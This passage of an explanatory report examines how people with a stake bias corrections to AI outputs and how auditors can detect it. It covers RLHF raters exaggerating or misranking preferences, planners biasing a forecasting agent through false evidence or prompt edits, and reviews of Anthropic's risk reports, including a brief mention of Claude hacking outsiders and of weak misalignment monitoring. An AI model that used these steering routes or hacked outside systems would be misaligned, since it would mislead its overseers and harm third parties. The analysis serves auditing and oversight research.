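These are good reasons to give a person the final decision, but that person need not be someone who gains from the result. A firm could ask sales staff for information and let a planner without a sales quota decide, much as Leitax put an independent group in charge of its forecasting process. However, the people closest to the customers often know the most, and they may put less work into a forecast that someone else can overrule. Separating the roles makes the most sense when the reviewer has a large stake and knowledge that is easy to write down and check.

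## Do biased corrections reach the training and safety checks of AI models?

Biased corrections can enter training when an AI model learns from human judgments, such as ratings, labels or edited outputs. A model that learns from outcomes, such as sales or loan defaults, can absorb them only indirectly, if the corrections changed those outcomes. Safety checks also depend on human judgment, often by employees of the company selling the model. Concern about training rests mostly on theory, and no public evidence shows that a developer's staff altered a risk assessment to suit their employer.

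### How a bias disappears from the records

Suppose a bank's model correctly estimates the loss on a type of loan at €100, and staff lower the estimate to €90 because they want to lend more. The bank then retrains the model on the figures staff approved.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | €100 | €100 |
| Baseline | €100 | €90 |
| Correction | −€10 | 0 |
| Final figure | €90 | €90 |

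An auditor who compares baselines with final figures will find a 10% markdown with the old model and none with the new one. Staff no longer need to interfere because the new model's baselines already include the markdown, though it may look as if they simply stopped. If the bank also tests both models against the approved figures, the new model will get a perfect score, and the old model, which was right, will appear to be €10 too high.

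Retraining can also spread the bias to loans that honest reviewers left alone. If staff marked down only half of these loans, and nothing in the data distinguished that half, the new model would estimate about €95 for all of them. The bias can grow too, if staff take 10% off whatever the model estimates instead of aiming for €90. The final figure would then fall to €81 after one retraining and about €73 after two.

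Training on actual losses would avoid this problem, because the model would learn the true €100. But some corrections change the outcomes themselves. If a planner cuts a sales forecast and the firm stocks too little, sales will fall short of demand, and a model trained on those sales will underestimate demand, as the bakery's AI may have done. Raising the forecast distorts the data less, since sales will still match demand unless the firm cuts prices to clear the surplus. The Swiss caseworkers changed outcomes by working harder on cases with short predictions.

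Large language models learn from both kinds of data. A coding model can learn from whether its programs pass tests, but no such test exists for whether an answer is tactful or helpful, so developers ask people to judge.

### How raters could steer a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. A common assumption is that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

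1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵍ)

where *g* is how much higher the rater would score A. A gap of 0.4 means that the rater picks A about 60% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Suppose a company trains an assistant on its employees' choices, and a salesperson slightly prefers answers that recommend their own product. If they chose honestly, they would pick those answers 60% of the time. If they acted as though their preference were five times as strong, they would pick them 88% of the time, and the model would move further in their direction. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when RLHF pools everyone's choices without tracking who made them, exaggerating almost always benefits the rater. Exaggerating more benefits them even more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal.

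Raters can also lie about which answer is better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that RLHF behaves like a Borda count election when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record. In a Borda count, a candidate earns points for each rival ranked below it. A rater can help a favorite answer by ranking its closest rival below answers the rater thinks are worse.

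Exaggeration would be hard to spot because it makes a rater look more consistent, which is usually a sign of careful work. Inconsistent raters can also skew results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or read the same question differently. In the two datasets they examined, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Raters need no motive to be inconsistent, so skewed ratings are weak evidence of strategy. But a firm that keeps only its most consistent raters could also keep those who exaggerate.

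### What it costs to make honesty the best policy

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that one strategic rater can be enough to ruin the result. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. For instance, a salesperson might claim to strongly prefer bullet points if the answers with bullet points happened to be the ones recommending their product.

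The paper also proves that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best possible model would give them, or 10% with ten raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater and the other nine want the opposite, most of the group is unhappy.

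The result assumes that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as its length or politeness, and that the raters represent the people the model should serve. It describes the worst case, so a company whose raters mostly agree could do much better. It also measures the loss in satisfaction rather than accuracy. If most raters want low risk estimates, a model that satisfies them will be less accurate.

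Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by also assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with some allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters give politeness weights of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the average and the median are both 4. If the last rater claims a weight of 26 instead, the average doubles to 8 but the median stays at 4. A rater can move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the median further from what they want.

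The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The model also gets closer to the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But adding raters increases part of the possible error. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

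A median does not protect against bias when most raters share a stake. If three of five raters work in sales and all want higher forecasts, the middle value will be one of theirs. To use a median, the developer also has to know which rater made each choice, and pooling removes that information.

Payment is another way to encourage honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) designs a scheme in which honest workers gain more influence or pay over time, much as Leitax gave more weight to departments with accurate forecasts. Leitax could compare forecasts with sales, but nobody later learns which of two AI answers was more helpful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes for questions with no known answer, including some that reward people for agreeing with one another. These could also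 fail in a department whose members share a stake in the outcome, because they could earn the reward by agreeing on the biased answer.

The theory assumes that raters care how the finished model behaves, but a contractor comparing answers to strangers' questions may not. Employees have more reason to care if their own edits train the system that will later score their clients or set their quotas. No field study appears to have documented raters deliberately steering a model, though such a study would be difficult because an exaggerated preference looks just like a genuinely strong one.

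### AI agents that adjust forecasts

A firm could give the job of correcting forecasts to an AI agent, which earns no bonus. The agent that Liao and colleagues tested on air-ticket sales must rate its confidence in each revision by the evidence for it. Two strong pieces of evidence that agree get a rating of 0.9, one strong piece gets 0.7, and a user's instruction alone gets 0.3. When sources conflict, the agent must give priority to lessons from past forecasts, then to sales from the same period in earlier years, and last to user instructions. If the baseline already reflects an event, the agent is supposed to leave the baseline unchanged.

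These rules would make it harder to hide the 100-unit cushion in the report's first example. A planner who told the agent to add 100 units would leave a record of a change with a confidence of 0.3 and no event to explain it. The agent also has no reason to make small edits just to look busy, as some human forecasters seemed to do.

The planner could instead tell the agent that a customer is about to order 100 units. The agent can't verify the customer's intentions, so the planner can still bias it through the evidence, as loan officers did by leaving out debts. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that outside evidence is only as reliable as its source. They suggest keeping better records of where it came from and asking users to approve important revisions, but approval would give the decision back to someone who may have a stake in it.

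False tips might lose their effect over time. Once actual sales are known, the system compares them with the baseline and the revised forecast, and stores a lesson for similar events. In a three-week test, this memory raised the average error in the second week from 12.4% to 13.2%, but cut it in the third from 8.0% to 5.2%. The test was too short to show much, and nobody in it was trying to mislead the agent. The stored lessons also don't record who reported an event, so if one planner invents orders, the agent may learn to discount every report of a large order, including honest planners' reports.

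Managers could influence the agent more directly. The software prevents changes to the baseline, but the ranking of evidence is only an instruction in the agent's prompt. Someone who can edit the prompt could rank a sales director's instructions first, which would have much the same effect as an overlay.

### When developers judge their own models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which its staff assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. These staff have a stake in the answer, because a high estimate could delay a product or invite regulation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra notes that outside scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from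 moving fast. A company can also benefit from a high estimate. If it is selling shares, as Anthropic was preparing to do in late 2026, it might want investors to think that AI is greatly speeding up its research.

Anthropic has let outsiders criticize these reports. It published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with one review by its own staff and one by METR. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR replied in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

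In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. Staff who were adjusting every judgment in the company's favor would probably not have raised the rating or disclosed the gap.

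METR reviewed two parts of that report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

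In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. It also thought the Risk Report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The disagreement was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more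 informative than "less than two".

The private and public versions are the closest this case comes to a baseline and a final output. The public one sounds more reassuring, but that doesn't necessarily make the difference a strategic correction. The public sentence agreed with the company's central estimate, and whoever wrote it may have dropped the qualification to be brief or to protect confidential information. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the difference.

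A letter to Congress is a clearer example of Anthropic making a favorable judgment that it later withdrew. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the letter blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. But the letter was a public statement, so its withdrawal doesn't show that anyone had changed an internal assessment.

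### What METR could not publish

From August 12 to October 29, METR also investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, but Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI.

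Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know more than they would after a silent redaction, but they have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Its unflattering reviews are evidence that these ties did not decide its conclusions, but the ties could still make METR a less independent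 second reviewer than it looks.

In a letter dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's main findings about its research. White refused to give the committee the unredacted version of the findings because the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

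## How can an auditor tell a strategic correction from an honest one?

An auditor can rarely tell why a reviewer made a particular correction, but can often tell whether many corrections, taken together, fit the reviewer's interests better than the facts. To do this, the auditor needs a record of what the model produced, what the reviewer changed, what happened afterwards and what the reviewer stood to gain. Even a strong pattern usually has a possible honest explanation, so much of the auditor's work is testing those explanations.

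### What the log must contain

| What to record | Details | What an auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | User, time, model version and output, including outputs the user threw away | Someone rerunning a prompt until a suitable answer appears |
| Every input | Data, documents, the prompt and any standing instructions | An unfavorable document that someone left out |
| The baseline | The output before any overlay or edit, in a field nobody can change | How far the final figure moved |
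| Each correction | Old and new figures, author, time and reason | Who made the change, and what they could have known |
| Each acceptance | Who approved the output unchanged, and when | Errors that a reviewer left alone |
| The outcome | What happened, including orders the firm could not fill | Whether the correction helped |

Reviewers should give their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, and in enough detail for someone else to check. For example, an auditor can verify "This customer cancelled its contract on March 3", but "market intelligence" is too vague to check.

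The log doesn't record what a reviewer stood to gain, so the auditor also needs the pay plan, quotas and targets that applied to each reviewer on the day of the correction. Companies usually keep these in separate, more sensitive files.

AI agents need a longer record because they take more steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to an action and its effect. The chain includes an entry each time one agent hands work to another. If a planner told one agent about a large order and a second agent made the forecast, the chain would show that the information came from the planner.

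### What the law and regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not specify that the logs must include a reviewer's edits or reasons, but logs for systems that identify people remotely must record who verified a match. Six months may also be too short to learn the outcome, since a borrower can default years after getting a loan, though banks must also keep these logs under financial-services rules. The logging rules have the same postponed start dates as the rules on human oversight, and none applies before December 2027.

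US banking regulators used to ask for something closer to an audit of corrections. In guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) told banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how well they performed. It also wanted the people who validated a model to have no stake in whether it passed. But the OCC treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model, and advised that a high override rate often meant the model needed revision. A high rate could also mean that employees benefit from overriding the model.

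The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends comparing outputs with outcomes and watching for conflicts of interest, for example between the people who build a model and those who check it, but its sections on validation, monitoring and governance don't mention overrides. The guidance is not enforceable. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it offers US banks little help in auditing corrections to a language model's output. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the regulators plan to request information about how banks use generative AI and AI agents.

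### Did the corrections help?

An auditor who has records of the baseline forecast, the corrected forecast and the outcome can calculate forecast value added, which is the baseline's error minus the corrected forecast's error. A single good result may be luck, so the auditor averages over many corrections.

A correction can't change the error by more than its own size, so the value added by a 40-unit change is between −40 and 40. Dividing a reviewer's total value added by the total size of their corrections gives a score between −1 and 1. An auditor can use this score to compare people who make large changes with people who make small ones. The comparison is fair only if the baselines they corrected were about equally good, because a poor model leaves more errors to fix.

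Value added measures accuracy, not motive, so the auditor also has to look at when people make corrections and who benefits.

### Five patterns that may reveal a motive

| Pattern | Self-interested explanation | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most corrections go in one direction | The reviewer gains from a higher or lower number | The baseline errs in the opposite direction |
| Final figures bunch just past a threshold | The reviewer moves cases just far enough to pass | Reviewers check borderline cases more carefully |
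| Corrections change around quarter-end | A target or bonus is due | Demand changes then, or new information arrives |
| Corrections change after a new pay plan | Reviewers respond to the new rewards | The firm changed its products, training or software at the same time |
| Reviewers treat similar, randomly assigned cases differently | Some reviewers have a stake | Reviewers differ in skill, knowledge or caution |

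Corrections that mostly go in one direction can be honest. If a model's forecasts are 5% too low on average, a good reviewer should mostly raise them. The auditor should therefore check which way the final figures err. If the model's forecasts were right on average but the final ones are 5% too high, the corrections introduced the bias, though the cause could be either optimism or self-interest.

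The reviewer's stake can be social as well as financial. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommendations about employees' ratings. The managers' instinct to protect workplace relationships brought back the bias the algorithm was meant to remove.

Strategic corrections can make scores bunch at or just above a cutoff. Suppose applicants need 60 points, and a model gives 40 people a 59 and another 40 a 60. After review, 15 people have 59 and 65 have 60. Careful checking should find mistakes in both directions, so if 25 people moved up and nobody moved down, the corrections look selective. The auditor can then compare outcomes, as researchers did for the loan officers who reran rejected applications. If the 25 do clearly worse than the people who scored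 60 from the start, many of the corrections were probably unjustified.

When corrections cluster at quarter-end, a company whose subsidiaries have different financial calendars can test whether seasonal demand is the cause. Seasonal demand is less likely if corrections peak in January at a subsidiary whose quarter ends then, but in December at subsidiaries whose quarters end in December. However, salespeople often offer discounts to meet a target, which can raise actual sales at quarter-end, so the auditor should also check whether the planners knew of any such discounts.

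When a firm introduces a new pay plan, the auditor can compare staff on the plan with staff whose pay did not change. Suppose the share of upward corrections rises from 50% to 70% in the first group and from 50% to 62% in the second. The plan then accounts for about 8 of the 20 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison should start when the firm announces the plan, because people may respond before it takes effect. At PharmaCo, much of the fall in overly high forecasts came before the accuracy bonus took effect.

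If a firm assigns cases to reviewers at random, a reviewer with unusual results can't blame difficult cases. The auditor can then compare reviewers who have a stake in the outcome with those who don't. This comparison can still mislead, because people who chose jobs with sales bonuses may differ from those who chose fixed salaries, for example by being more optimistic.

### A suspicious quarter-end

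Suppose an auditor examines 100 corrections from the middle of a quarter and 100 from the end.

| | Mid-quarter | Quarter-end |
|---|---|---|
| Upward corrections | 52 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average error of the baseline | 10% | 10% |
| Average error after correction | 9% | 13% |
| Forecast value added | +1 point | −3 points |

The change in direction is unlikely to be due to chance. If upward corrections were equally likely in both periods, and planners decided on each one separately, a difference this large would occur less than once in 10,000 audits. The evidence is weaker if planners raised whole groups of forecasts together. With 20 groups of five in each period, chance would produce such a difference about 6% of the time.

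The more individual results vary, the more likely it is that the change in accuracy is luck. If the value added by single corrections has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 corrections has a margin of error of about 2 points. The mid-quarter gain of 1 point could then be luck, but the quarter-end loss of 3 points probably isn't.

The average error also doesn't show what the planners got wrong. Suppose sales are 100 units. One planner raises a forecast from 110 to 113, though it was already too high. Another raises a forecast from 90 to 113, and is right that the baseline was too low but overshoots. In both cases the error goes from 10% to 13%, so the auditor needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their size.

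The table does not show why the planners raised the forecasts. They may have expected a rush of orders that never came, or they may have wanted to match a sales target, which is the game Mello calls enforcing. The increases are evidence against sandbagging, since planners who wanted easier quotas would have lowered the forecasts.

The auditor can learn more by separating the quarter-end corrections according to who needed a higher number.

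| Sales units at quarter-end | Upward corrections | Average error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Behind on their target | 56 of 60 | 10% → 15% |
| Already at their target | 24 of 40 | 10% → 10% |

All of the lost accuracy now comes from units that were behind, which makes enforcing much more plausible. But such a unit might also launch a last-minute promotion whose effect its planners sincerely overestimate. That explanation is less likely if the log contains no promotion and the planners' reasons are vague, or if the same errors return every quarter.

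At that point the auditor could reasonably tell management that corrections in these units follow the sales target and make forecasts worse. To accuse a particular planner of padding, the auditor would need more evidence, such as a message from a manager asking for a higher number.

### An audit of bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) audits overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they could consider only the risks that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A points-based tool, in use from 2016 to early 2020, rated each risk from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention, but judges often overruled it.

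Comparing the judges' misconduct rates directly would be unfair, because a judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see less misconduct than one who releases nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would instead release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those (17.5%) would commit misconduct, the judge's choices have raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

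The judge jailed some defendants the algorithm would have released, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. This missing information can make an audit useless. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the auditor assumes that all the jailed defendants would have caused trouble or that none would.

The researchers could narrow this range because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, so the researchers could use lenient judges' cases to learn about the people whom strict judges jailed. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 70%, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second judge releases 80% and the misconduct rate is 13%, while a third releases 90% and the rate is 14%. Extending that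 line suggests a rate of about 15% if judges released everyone in the group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation for many risk scores. Their estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, but the results were similar with other methods, including one that did not extend the trend that far.

The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would also have prevented their good decisions.

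Counting overrides would not have identified the better judges, because they overrode the tool about as often as the weaker judges did. The two groups also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

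The audit measured judges' skill better than their motives. It compared judges with the algorithm at the judges' own release rates, so by design it did not measure how strict they were overall. A judge who jailed more people out of fear of blame, but chose them exactly in order of their risk scores, would have matched the algorithm and passed.

After police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail other low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but it could also be self-protection, since a judge worried about bad press might have done the same.

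Bail decisions suit this kind of audit because the law gives judges a single aim. A bakery manager, by contrast, may reasonably accept a larger forecast error to keep the shelves full, so forecasting less accurately than the algorithm isn't always a fault. The bail tool was also much simpler than current AI, although its scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model did.

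### People behave differently when someone checks

An audit can change the behavior it is supposed to measure. In the Upwork experiment, Almog found that freelancers followed good AI advice less often when an evaluator could see how much they used it. A firm could reduce this pressure by showing individual override records to auditors but not to the managers who decide on pay and promotion.

Checking can also change which mistakes people make. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied professional tennis umpires before and after 2006, when tournaments began letting players challenge calls. After a challenge, a stadium screen showed where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, so everyone saw when an umpire was wrong.

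Overturning a wrong "in" call during a rally settled who had won the point, but a wrong "out" call had already stopped play. The chair umpire then had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could start another dispute.

After the change, umpires called close balls in more often. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The study found no evidence that umpires became less accurate overall, so an auditor who looked only at total errors would have missed the shift.

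The tournaments did not introduce challenges at random, and the study had only 109 matches from before the change, compared with 589 after it. Among tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. But umpires also adjusted within matches. After a public reversal, they became less likely to make the kind of call that had just been overturned.

In most corrections a person checks a machine's decisions, the reverse of tennis, where a machine checked people's. A similar shift could still happen if a firm investigated overrides but never examined accepted outputs. Reviewers might then override less and let more of the AI's errors through.

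Firms may want to use AI as the auditor because it is cheap. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment with 208 online workers in which ChatGPT graded image captions. The grading cost $11.67 and took a day of programming to set up. Three graduate students graded the same captions for $6,480.

The researchers told about half the workers that ChatGPT would judge their captions and the rest that a person would. Everyone could earn $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent 85 seconds on each instead of 94. Both people and AI rated their captions worse than others of the same length. The workers who expected ChatGPT were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers measured mainly by whether workers pasted in text. If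 a firm used AI to review planners' reasons for their corrections, it might get longer explanations with less substance, though the experiment did not test this.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) studied dishonesty in a laboratory. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it, earning more for higher numbers. A person or a machine might check the report, and participants caught lying paid a substantial penalty. The amount of cheating did not differ significantly between the two auditors when the checking rules were clear, but people cheated more under the machine when the rules were vague. Fewer of them exaggerated slightly, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

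This is a reason to tell staff how an automated audit works. If the rules are vague, an auditor who looks for many small distortions might miss a few large ones. But each participant made only one report and had no useful knowledge to add. A planner who mixes real information with padding has a more convincing excuse and may respond differently.

### Using blind review to find a cushion

In a blind review, someone with no stake makes their own estimate without seeing the baseline, the correction or the name of the person who made it, so they can't simply agree with a colleague or treat a number differently because it came from AI.

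But the blind reviewer may lack the first reviewer's private information. For example, the planner's forecast of 1,070 units combined a baseline of 1,000 with a lost customer (−50), a false trend (+20) and a cushion (+100). A blind reviewer with the same sales data might see the same false trend and estimate 1,020. The auditor then reveals the planner's stated reason, the lost customer, and the reviewer lowers the estimate to 970. The remaining 100-unit difference from the planner's forecast is the cushion.

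Comparing the forecast with actual sales would not have isolated the cushion as well, because the difference would also include the honest mistake. Real estimates vary too much for one comparison to be reliable, so an auditor would need several blind reviewers or many forecasts. Planners could also invent a reason that nobody can check.

### Making random checks work

A firm could blindly review a random sample of outputs, since reviewing every one would be expensive. The sample should include outputs that people accepted unchanged, so that staff can't avoid scrutiny by leaving errors alone. The firm can announce how often it checks and what it looks for without revealing which cases it will choose.

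Suppose the firm checks a random share *r* of forecasts, and an auditor who checks a padded forecast recognizes the padding with probability *d*. Someone who pads *n* forecasts gets caught at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *rd*)ⁿ. If the firm checks 5% of forecasts and auditors recognize one padded forecast in four, a planner who pads 60 forecasts a year has a 53% chance of getting caught, compared with about 1% for a planner who pads one. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch habitual padding than a single large distortion.

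A firm can also use random selection to observe outcomes that its decisions would otherwise hide. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants its loan officers wanted to refuse, then see how many repaid. The lender would take on some extra defaults. A court would find such an experiment much harder to justify in bail cases, because mistakes could endanger the public.

Heavy fines are a poor way to make up for infrequent checks. With a 1.25% chance of detection per padded forecast, a fine would have to exceed 80 times the gain to deter someone who cared only about money. Many of the people who paid it could be innocent. Suppose the firm checks 1,000 corrections, 50 padded and 950 honest. If the checks flag a quarter of the padded ones and wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones, they flag about 12 padded corrections and 48 honest ones. Four out of five flagged corrections would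 then be honest, so a flag is better used to ask for an explanation than to punish anyone.
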